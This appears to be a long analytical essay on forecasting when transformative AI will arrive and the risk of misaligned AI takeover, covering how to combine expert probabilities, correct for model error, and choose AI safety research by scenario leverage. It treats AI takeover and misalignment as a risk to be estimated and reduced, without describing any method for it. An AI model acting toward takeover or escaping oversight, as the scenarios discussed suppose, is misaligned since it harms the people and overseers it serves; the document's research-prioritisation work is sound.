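The main result of Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* depends on this choice. Bates asked 42 people, a third of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step in an argument like Carlsmith's. In each of 5,000 simulations, Bates picked one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was below 3% in about half of the simulations and at least 50% in about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds gave a risk of 1.6%, compared with 18.7% when Bates ignored the spread of answers. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that people overestimate the risk because they find it hard to reason about uncertain steps.

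However, the spread of answers does not by itself lower the ordinary mean. Suppose two independent steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The overall risk is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The ordinary mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two steps' average probabilities (50% × 50%). The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 13%. In Bates's simulations the ordinary mean was 9.7%, so the choice of average accounts for nearly half of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%.

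One reply to Bates used two biased coins to argue for betting on the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Someone flips a fair coin to choose between a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10% for heads and also about 10% for tails. This example doesn't quite apply to Bates, who averaged odds, because the geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds. But averaging odds also gives the wrong answer if the two coins land heads 1% and 49% of the time. The chance of heads is then 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A bet that wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails earns $5 on average, but someone who believed the 9% would refuse it.

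Averaging probabilities is therefore right when one of several models is correct and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that the other method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, can contradict itself. Suppose three experts divide the arrival of AI among three periods: before 2030, from 2030 to 2034, and later. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean gives every period 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. The chance of arrival before 2035 is then 65% if we add the first two periods, but 67.5% if we combine the experts' forecasts for "before 2035" directly.

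Plain averages can also mislead, because one extreme estimate can dominate them. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 10%, the average is 1%, which makes the ticket seem well worth buying. Commenters on the same post also report that medians and averages based on odds have beaten plain averages on Metaculus questions. Those methods suit forecasters of similar skill who have all considered the same arguments. Estimates of AI risk look more like rival models, because sceptics and worried experts have incompatible pictures of what powerful AI will do, so the 9.7% is a better summary of Bates's survey than the 1.6%. Even 9.7% may be too low, since Bates mixed answers from different people. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, keeping each person's answers together would raise the mean.

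### Shared evidence and deference

Any kind of average gives the wrong answer when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each moves to two thirds, so each has found evidence worth odds of 2 to 1. If they found the same evidence, the right combined answer is still two thirds. If they found independent evidence, the odds multiply to 4 to 1, or 80%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives these two answers as the ends of a scale, with the right answer depending on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends averaging when the evidence overlaps heavily, and something closer to adding when it does not.

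Whether forecasters share evidence can greatly change the combined estimate for transformative AI, because base rates give it such a low starting probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forecasters start at 4% and each moves to 35% after seeing some evidence. The combined estimate is 35% if they both relied on the same report, but 87% if their evidence is independent.

Extremising means pushing a combined estimate further from the middle to allow for forecasters having separate evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that a combined estimate should be extremised less when the experts share more information, and should sometimes be moved back towards the middle. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremising because they already agree closely.

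People who forecast AI share a lot of evidence. METR's report influenced most of the forecasters who moved to earlier dates in November, so their agreement is partly METR's judgement counted several times. If n forecasters are equally reliable and any two have errors with a correlation of r, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, the answer is 1.2. It is therefore better to list the separate pieces of evidence than to count the people who find them convincing.

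Deference causes the same problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses 5% for some new risk. Others read the figure and stay close to it, so newcomers see an expert consensus around 5%. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the consensus. Forecasters can limit this by writing down their own estimate before looking at anyone else's, and by publishing both that estimate and the one they reach after deferring.

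Most people still have to defer to someone else's judgment. 80,000 Hours compares disagreement about AI to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. A passenger would be foolish to ignore the danger just because the experts disagree. But if all the worried experts had spoken to the same mechanic, the passenger would want to know how reliable that mechanic was.

Track records help somewhat in deciding whom to trust. Todd finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. A good rule would have been to assume that anything they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 29 months later. Even if that takes three times as long, OpenAI would reach the goal in January 2033, before 2035. But Todd tested short forecasts during a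 period of fast progress, and company leaders have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. Their record also doesn't help in judging whether the outcome will be good.

### Allowing for a model to be wrong

A model gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the model is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the law of total probability:

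P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe given such a flaw, the total chance of the catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

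Serious flaws are at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88% of them.

The same reasoning raises very low estimates of AI risk. If an argument gives a 0.1% risk but has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%, the total risk is about 0.6%.

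For moderate probabilities, Ord and colleagues expect the correction for possible flaws in an argument to be tiny, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. This holds when flaws are rare, but models of AI timelines fail much more often. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculation. A timelines model might rest on the theory that AI progress follows effective compute. It could apply this theory by estimating the time horizon at which AI could replace programmers, but Lifland and colleagues admit that there may be no such finite horizon. Their older model also contained a bug in its calculations. If we give the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model 75% and the calculation 97%, the whole argument has a 65% chance of being sound. The correction can lower high estimates as well as raise low ones. If the model gives a 95% probability of arrival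 before 2035, and the probability is 40% when the argument fails, the corrected estimate is only 76%.

### A worked estimate for 2035

A full estimate needs one clearly defined event. In this example, the event is that AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2035, whether or not anyone sells it. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Picture of AI progress | Weight | Chance before 2035 without a slowdown | Product |
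|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Futures Project's November forecasts | 50% | 85% | 42.5% |
| Slower progress, as in tests on real work | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| The expert panel, adjusted | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Mixture | 100% | | 66.5% |

The 85% extends the highest November figure, 65% before 2028, by assuming a chance of about 11% in each later year. The 30% is more than double the panel's 13%, to allow for the easier definition, the assumption of no slowdown and the news since May. Base rates have no separate row because all three forecasts already go beyond them.

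Each weight is a credence that the picture in that row is right, so the weighted arithmetic mean is appropriate. The geometric mean of the odds, with the same weights, gives 69%, so the choice of method makes little difference here. The second and third rows already allow for the possibility that the November model is wrong, so lowering the 85% for that reason would count it twice.

The next step removes the assumption that nobody slows AI down. With a 30% chance of a substantial slowdown, and a 40% chance that the AI arrives before 2035 anyway, the unconditional probability is

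0.7 × 0.665 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.59

Someone who trusted only the November forecasts would get 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 71.5%. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input and its central value | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the November forecasts (50%) | 20% | 51% | 80% | 66% |
| Chance of arrival despite a slowdown (40%) | 15% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
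| Chance of a slowdown (30%) | 10% | 64% | 60% | 51% |
| Figure from the November forecasts (85%) | 70% | 53% | 95% | 62% |
| Figure for slower progress (60%) | 40% | 54% | 75% | 62% |
| Adjusted figure for the panel (30%) | 15% | 56% | 50% | 61% |

(When the weight on the November forecasts changes, the other two weights keep their ratio of 3 to 2.)

The result depends most on how far to trust the November forecasts and on what a slowdown would achieve, and much less on the exact figure for the panel.

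The table also treats a slowdown as equally likely whichever picture is right, although people are more likely to demand one if AI is advancing quickly. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 40%, 25% and 10% in the three rows, and the chance that transformative AI arrives despite it is 50%, 30% and 15%. The estimate then falls only from 59% to 57%.

Changing every input at once moves the estimate much further, to 24% with the values least favourable to early arrival and 86% with the most favourable. A stricter definition lowers the estimate. Ord's "and" definition, for example, also requires technological progress to have doubled. If AI that beats top experts has a 75% chance of meeting that standard before 2035, the estimate falls from 59% to 44%, somewhat above the roughly 35% that Ord's own forecast implied in March.

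### The case against a single number

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. They recognise three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and records of thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and how governments will respond to it. That leaves personal judgement, and in the 2022 persuasion tournament, estimates varied by a factor of 100 or more even within the middle of the expert group and the middle of the superforecaster group. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that an estimate nobody can explain is not a justification.

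They also doubt that track records can show whose judgement to trust. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%, and calculate that telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. But this assumes that researchers score every kind of event together. If researchers looked only at 1,000 events with a true probability of 0.1%, the second forecaster would expect about ten to happen, and only about one would. Finding 1,000 rare events relevant to AI takeover is the harder problem.

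Another of their arguments is that scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate. A forecaster who is torn between 0.1% and 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. However, 5% is also the right probability for a bet if the two figures are equally likely to be correct, so the forecast is exaggerated only if the 10% deserves less weight than the forecaster gives it.

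These objections apply much more to the chance of a good outcome than to the date of arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of economic effects and of sufficiently precise AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They recommend policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single overall probability does not show.

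### Imprecise credences

A more philosophical objection is that a single number is more precise than the evidence supports. Someone may be willing to bet on an event at odds implying a 1% chance, and against it at odds implying 10%, but refuse to bet either way at any odds in between. On one view, this person has an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A range can also show how much we know, which a single number can't. A coin that has landed heads in half of 1,000 tosses and a bent coin that nobody has tossed may both get a credence of 50%, although we know far more about the first.

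The philosopher Adam Elga objected that people with imprecise credences can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone's credence that transformative AI will arrive before 2035 runs from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers a bet that loses $10 if AI arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't, followed by another that wins $15 if AI arrives and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the first bet loses money on average if the probability is 80%, and the second does if it is 10%, so this person may refuse both. Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, but real decisions rarely come in pairs that offset each other like this.

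A more practical reply is that people have to act, and their actions imply probabilities even if they never state any. Suppose a company that cares only about expected cost pays $1 million for a precaution that would save it $10 million if transformative AI arrives before 2035. It is acting as if the probability is at least 10%. Because this is only a lower limit, the company can make a sensible choice without deciding between 30% and 60%.

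titotal quotes the argument, from a commenter on one of Scott Alexander's posts, that inventing a number and using it to decide can be better than inventing the decision. titotal's answer is that an invented number will usually be a poor one, so people should keep track of which of their inputs come from data. One of titotal's examples is a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and modestly gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. titotal thinks estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

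Words can confuse people even more than numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Nobody would have noticed that "optimist" covered such different beliefs if Khan hadn't given a number, although Narayanan and Kapoor take the story as evidence that numbers mean little to policymakers.

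### Choosing between a range and a point

A range is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. The worked estimate runs from 24% to 86%, so anyone who would take a precaution at a 20% chance of arrival can take it without settling on 59%. If the precaution is worth taking only above 50%, the range includes values that lead to different decisions. The decision-maker then needs either a single figure, for which the weighted mean is the natural choice, or better evidence about the inputs that matter most.

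A range is also more informative than a single estimate when that estimate would depend mainly on the method used, as is often true for the risk of catastrophe. The three risk estimates of 0.3%, 8% and 44% average to 17% or less than 6%, depending on the type of average, so a report should give all three and explain why they differ. But a range should describe uncertainty about one event. MacAskill's 75%, 63% and 5% apply to three different standards of a good outcome, so reporting them as "5–75%" would make a choice between definitions look like uncertainty about the future.

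## Using the estimates to choose research

Someone preparing for transformative AI next year would choose different work from someone preparing for it in 2045. The expected benefit of work aimed at one scenario is

benefit = probability of the scenario × gain in the chance of success × value of success

The last two terms are conditional on the scenario occurring. Their product is the scenario's leverage, which is how much a unit of work improves the outcome in that case.

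The most likely scenario doesn't always deserve the most work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of one person's research on the scenario where transformative AI arrives by 2028 would cut the risk of AI takeover in that scenario by 0.5 percentage points. A year spent on the scenario where it arrives after 2035 would cut the risk there by only 0.1 points, because many more people will be working on the problem by then. If the late scenario has a 60% probability and the early one 20%, work on the late scenario cuts the overall risk by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 points, while work on the early one cuts it by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 points, despite being aimed at a scenario only a third as likely.

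In its note on leverage, Forethought separates work that makes takeover less likely from work that improves the future if there is no takeover. If P is the chance of no takeover and V is the value of the future without one, the total value is P × V. The gain from raising P by one percentage point is therefore proportional to V, and the gain from raising V by one point is proportional to P.

This comparison depends on what counts as a good outcome. If P is 75%, an invented figure, and V is 27%, Mia Taylor's estimate of the chance of a near-best future without takeover, then a point of V is worth almost three times as much as a point of P. With MacAskill's 6.8% for V, it is worth 11 times as much. But for someone who only wants to avoid takeovers, coups and other catastrophes, V is 77% on Taylor's figures, and the two are worth about the same. A point of V may also be much harder to gain than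 a point of P, since nobody has a proven method for giving powerful people better values.

### Work does most when success is uncertain

How much a year of research reduces the risk of takeover may depend on how large the risk already is. A common assumption is that a given amount of work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever they start. This is the same as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. Solving for p and differentiating gives

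dp/dL = p(1 − p)

A small shift in the log-odds therefore has an effect proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%.

| Chance of success | p(1 − p) | After multiplying the odds by 1.1 | After multiplying the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10.9% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 52.4% | 91% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 90.8% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The reason for the assumption is that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and a little extra work matters only if humanity would otherwise have narrowly failed. If the chance of a good outcome is 10%, the problem is probably much too hard for a little help to be enough, and if the chance is 90%, the problem is probably easy enough to solve without it.

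On this assumption, disagreement about risk matters a lot for choosing research. For the three risk estimates averaged earlier, p(1 − p) is 0.003 (the superforecasters' 0.3%), 0.07 (Carlsmith's 8%) and 0.25 (the 44% that Shlegeris's figure may imply). Someone who accepts the 44% estimate should expect the same research to prevent about 80 times as much risk as someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate would, and about three times as much as someone who accepts Carlsmith's.

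The assumption fails in several situations. Very large improvements don't follow the formula. In the last column, multiplying the odds by ten adds slightly more at 10% than at 50%. Some work removes a fixed share of the risk. A safeguard that would stop a third of takeovers adds 30 points if the chance of success is 10%, but only about three if it is 90%. The benefit of work can also depend on outside factors. If survival requires both an alignment method and a treaty, and the treaty has a 10% chance, even perfect alignment research can't raise the chance of survival above 10%.

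A 50% estimate can also be the average of two very different possibilities. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be so easy that humanity has a 99% chance of a good outcome or so hard that it has a 1% chance. The average is 50%, but p(1 − p) is about 0.01 in either case, so a little extra work achieves about a twenty-fifth of what it would if the chance were actually 50%. In general, the average of p(1 − p) equals its value at the average p minus the variance of p. People whose estimate is 50% because they can't decide between two extreme views should expect less from marginal research than people who think the problem is moderately difficult.

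### Does early arrival offer more leverage?

The usual argument for concentrating on early arrival is that few people are preparing for it, so each person's work makes more difference, and that the risk of takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both points but gives reasons to think that working on later scenarios has advantages too.

Resources can grow over time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, which over eight years would multiply it by between two and six. Somebody who recruits and trains others now could therefore have much more help by 2035. But a larger field has fewer easy opportunities left. If each doubling of total effort brings the same benefit, an hour of work is worth half as much once the total has doubled. A training programme that doubles its output while everyone else does the same therefore gains nothing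 by waiting. And if governments start spending heavily on safety, total effort could grow much faster than any one group's.

Researchers would also understand the problem better by 2035. Forethought points out that people have only in the last few years analysed in depth some important dangers, such as AI-enabled coups. But people who worry about AI risk have close connections with today's leading companies, and would probably lose influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

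Forethought's most original argument is that the value of avoiding AI takeover depends on when companies fully automate AI research. Taylor used the four-factor estimate of the chance of a near-best future and found that avoiding takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if full automation comes by the end of 2035 instead of 2027. MacAskill's ratio is 1.54. If a project would cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, a project for the 2027 scenario has higher leverage only if it cuts the risk by more than 1.29 points using Taylor's ratio, or 1.54 using MacAskill's.

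Neither threshold accounts for how likely the scenarios are. If arrival in 2027 is twice as likely as arrival in 2035, the thresholds fall by half, to about 0.65 and 0.77 points. If arrival in 2027 is half as likely, they double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

Higher risk in 2027 could offset Taylor's ratio but probably not MacAskill's. Suppose the chance of no takeover, p, is 60% for 2027 and 75% for 2035 (both figures are invented). Then p(1 − p) is 0.24 for 2027 and 0.19 for 2035, so the same small shift in log-odds raises p 1.28 times as much in 2027, which almost exactly cancels Taylor's 1.29. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, higher risk in 2027 can't contribute a factor of more than 1.33 if p is 75% for 2035. To offset MacAskill's 1.54, a year of work would also have to shift the log-odds more in 2027.

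Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well have such a reason, and advises them to concentrate on early arrival. It advises funders to plan for arrival closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, with little time to train people or start organisations. If AI improves more slowly in the later scenario, funders might also have a long period in which to hire thousands of human-level AI researchers. Forethought tentatively recommends planning for about 2045 to people trying to improve the future in other ways, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in later scenarios and their work is wasted if it doesn't.

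Some projects suit only one period. Outreach to high school students and help for junior politicians who might later hold high office would achieve little by 2027. Building up AI safety research in China takes a long time and would matter more in later scenarios, in which China is more likely to lead. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if transformative AI comes soon.

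### What AI safety leaders want more of

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found a split similar to the one Forethought recommends. Respondents rated whether the field should put more or fewer resources into each problem, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more into it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards less.

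The group as a whole most wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78 and was supported by 43 of the 59 respondents. Work on making the future better in other ways averaged +0.51. When asked to pick up to three kinds of work that needed significantly more resources, respondents favoured advocacy and policy, and only 15% picked technical safety research.

The averages are hard to interpret. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another, while others may have wanted everything to grow. Respondents could also think misalignment is the most important problem and still score it slightly below zero, if it already gets most of the money. Critics of the survey complained about memos that had promoted work on AI-assisted seizures of power, and these memos may have raised that work's score.

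The split by timeline doesn't show that earlier dates cause people to favour work on misalignment. Respondents who gave earlier dates also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Leaders who moved their dates forward in November may not have changed their priorities to match.

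### Ord's case for planning across many dates

*Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought, recommends against betting on any one date. Ord's median was 2038, but his 80% interval ran from three to 100 years away. He thinks most people should have a similarly wide range, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are very uncertain. A government can't use this uncertainty to justify picking whichever date suits it, just as a mayor can't ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt. People also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until AI is already changing the world.

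Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, when humanity would be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be planning as if it will arrive early, rather than just hedging against that possibility. As a result, they may undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results.

Ord gives examples from his own career. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There was time after all, and people who now work on the largest risks tell him that the book inspired them. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now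 has hundreds of practitioners. These examples are all successes, so they show what slow projects can achieve but not how often such projects succeed.

A new book takes about five years to have a real effect. Ord estimates a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, which reduces the book's value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, accounting for AI timelines still leaves it the best about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

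Plans for a late arrival also have to work after politics and the industry have changed. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the industry, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises people planning for a late arrival to avoid plans that depend on today's politicians and companies. He also warns them against statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for a decade.

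Ryan Greenblatt, replying on LessWrong to the Forethought essay, agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He thinks most kinds of work have more leverage in early scenarios because those scenarios are riskier. They are also easier to plan for, because less will have changed, and people think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

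That last point is probably Greenblatt's strongest. A method for monitoring today's AI agents may still be useful in 2035, but a PhD finished in 2032 is no help if transformative AI arrives in 2028. The counterargument he finds most persuasive is that much of the field should try to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He disagrees with both claims but is very uncertain.

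The choice of research also depends on personal circumstances. Another commenter on LessWrong found Ord's essay encouraging for people who are too young or have too little money to contribute soon. A first-year student has little leverage in 2027, however much the average researcher has, and could reasonably spend several years learning even if transformative AI is fairly likely to arrive early.

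### What changed in November 2026

Ord's 20% looks low beside the November forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Assuming a 10% or 11% chance in each later year if it hasn't arrived by then, the chance before 2032, about when a book started now would have its effect, is 57–78%. These figures assume no deliberate slowdown and use an easier threshold than Ord's, so they somewhat exaggerate the difference from his estimate.

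Let F be the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off. Compare the slow project with a quick one that is useful whenever AI comes. If the quick project has k times as much leverage when AI comes early as when it comes late, the slow project is the better choice only if, in the late scenario, it achieves more than

1 + kF / (1 − F)

times as much as the quick one.

| Chance that AI arrives first (F) | Value left in the slow project | Multiple needed if k = 1 | Multiple needed if k = 3 |
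|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord in March) | 80% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 57% (low end for November) | 43% | 2.3 | 5 |
| 78% (high end for November) | 22% | 4.5 | 12 |

Many good books and research fields could pass the test in the top row. Only projects with a very large possible benefit, such as founding a movement or an important new field, would pass the one in the bottom row.

Jurkovic (2026) draws much stronger conclusions in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. His median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or a sharp slowdown within the next 6–12 months. He thinks most people in non-technical AI safety jobs are doing work that won't produce results by then. He wants them to press AI companies to slow down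 voluntarily, or lobby California for a law or executive order. If there is an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, he would also have them lobby the federal government.

Jurkovic would like technical researchers outside the companies to do work that would make a pause practical, such as measuring AI progress and how companies use their computing power. He also wants them to investigate incidents and signs of misalignment inside the companies. He thinks some people should still work directly on alignment, in case superintelligence does come soon. Lifland and colleagues agree about the urgency and would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

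Campaigns for a slowdown don't fit the simple rule, because they try to change the probabilities of the scenarios. Their benefit is the probability they move from one scenario to another, multiplied by the difference in value between the two. With Taylor's figures and the invented 60% and 75% chances of no takeover, the probability of a near-best future is 0.60 × 21%, or about 13%, for 2027 and 0.75 × 27%, or about 20%, for 2035. Moving one percentage point of probability from 2027 to 2035 adds about 0.08 percentage points to the overall chance of a near-best future. If arrival in 2027 has a 40% probability, cutting takeover risk in that scenario by one percentage point adds 0.4 × 1 × 0.21, also about 0.08 percentage points.

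A campaign that makes an eight-year delay one percentage point more likely would then be worth about as much as research that cuts takeover risk in 2027 by one percentage point. This probably overstates the campaign's value, since a pause might last only a year or two, and AI may improve very quickly once it ends. Jurkovic's recommendation depends on how likely such campaigns are to succeed, which is much harder to forecast than AI capabilities.

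Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are changing their minds too fast. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at research to AI that excels at everything. That step might depend on collecting data in other fields, which METR did not study. If Tadepalli is right, projects that take three to five years to produce results could still finish in time to matter, even if companies automate AI research in 2027. But those projects would have to succeed while AI research was moving very fast, and some decisions about safety might already have been made.

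Mowshowitz thinks a good plan has to be ready in time if something decisive happens in 2027, and still work if nothing does. A field can meet this standard by dividing its work, so no single project has to do both.

The November forecasts make early arrival look more likely than it did in January 2026, but newcomers now have less leverage over it. When Forethought published its advice that January, a researcher had about 23 months before the end of 2027. By early December, only 13 remained. Someone who needs six months to become useful could have spent about three quarters of the first period doing useful work, but only about half of the second.

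### Dividing work among three scenarios

The next example applies the rule to work on preventing takeover. All the inputs are invented, but the probabilities are close to the earlier estimate of 59% for arrival before 2035. The values of success follow Forethought's finding that success is worth most in the middle period. The third column gives the shift in log-odds from a year of work, relative to the middle scenario.

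| Arrival | Chance of no takeover | Relative shift in log-odds | Relative value of success | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 29 |
| 2029–2034 | 75% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 24 |
| 2035 or later | 80% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 12 |

Leverage here is p(1 − p) times the next two columns, multiplied by 100. For the early scenario, that is 0.24 × 1.2 × 1.0 × 100, or about 29. The next table multiplies leverage by three sets of probabilities.

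| Probabilities (early, middle, late) | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | **8.6** | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | **7.2** | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 5.8 | **9.8** | 4.6 |

In the first row, the late scenario is the most likely but has the lowest score. In the second row, the probability of arrival before 2035 falls from 60% to 50%, and the ranking stays the same. In the third row, that probability is 60% again, but ten percentage points have moved from the early scenario to the middle one, which now ranks first. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of transformative AI before 2035 and still be right to choose different research.

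Research aimed at the early scenario is the better choice if that scenario is at least 0.85 times as likely as the middle one. If the two probabilities add up to 60%, the early scenario needs a probability of at least 27.5%. Mowshowitz's and the AI Futures Project's views on 2027 differ enough to fall on opposite sides of such a threshold.

The reversal also assumes that work for one scenario is useless in the others. If Greenblatt is right that early work carries over, and it keeps half its effect in the middle scenario, its score in the third row rises from 5.8 to 10.6 and it ranks first again. Work for the middle scenario ranks first in that row only if less than about 41% of the early work's effect carries over.

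A whole field shouldn't put everyone on the top scenario, because later recruits to a scenario add less than the first ones. If each doubling of the work on a scenario brings the same benefit, the best split is in proportion to the scores. The first row gives 42% for early, 36% for middle and 22% for late arrival, and the third row gives 29%, 48% and 23%. Going from the first row to the third switches one person's best choice from early to middle arrival, but it should move only about an eighth of the field.

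An individual should also consider what others are doing. Suppose the first row is right but the field divides its work 70%, 20% and 10%. The value of one more researcher is proportional to the score divided by the share, which gives about 12, 37 and 46. The next researcher would do the most good on the late scenario, although it has the lowest score. If Ord is right to suspect that the field is betting on early arrival, that would be a similar reason to work on something slower.

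### When better forecasts are worth paying for

Forecasting helps people choose research only if it could change what they do. Its value is

(average benefit when people choose after seeing the result) − (benefit of the best choice now)

Under the first set of probabilities, a researcher might be sure of the 60% for arrival before 2035 but unsure how it divides between the early and middle scenarios. The current split is 50–50, so early work is best, with a score of 8.6. A study might move the early share to 70% or to 30%. These results must be equally likely, because a rational forecaster expects, on average, to have the same credence after a study as before it.

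If the early share rises to 70%, the researcher works on the early scenario and scores 12.1. If it falls to 30%, the researcher switches to the middle scenario and scores 10.2. The average is 11.2, which is 29% more than 8.6, so the study would be worth doing if it takes up no more than 23% of the available working time.

A weaker study is worth much less. If it could move the early share only to 55% or 45%, the lower result would be just below the 46% at which the researcher should switch. The gain would be about 1.5%, which justifies less than four working days a year. A study that could move the share only to 52% or 48% is worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it is, because the researcher would choose early work either way.

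But one study can inform many people. If 1,000 researchers each gained 1.5%, the total would be about 15 researcher-years, far more than most forecasting projects take. This assumes that all of them would act on the result and could change fields without losing much time. But a specialist who needs a year to retrain should ignore most changes in the forecast, and someone whose work is useful whenever AI arrives gains little from a better estimate of when that will be.

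Six months of study uses up nearly half of the time left before the end of 2027 but only a small part of the time before 2040, so delay does the most harm in the scenario where work may have the most effect. Waiting until January 2028 would show, without any study, whether the earliest forecasts were right, but if they were, people who had waited would have done nothing in time to help.

For the choice in this example, the most useful forecasts are of how soon AI that automates AI research will lead to AI that can do everything else, because the answer shifts probability between the early and middle scenarios. The conditional-trees project scored questions by how much their answers would change a forecast of extinction. Funders deciding which questions to pay for could instead score them by how often the answers would change which projects they support.
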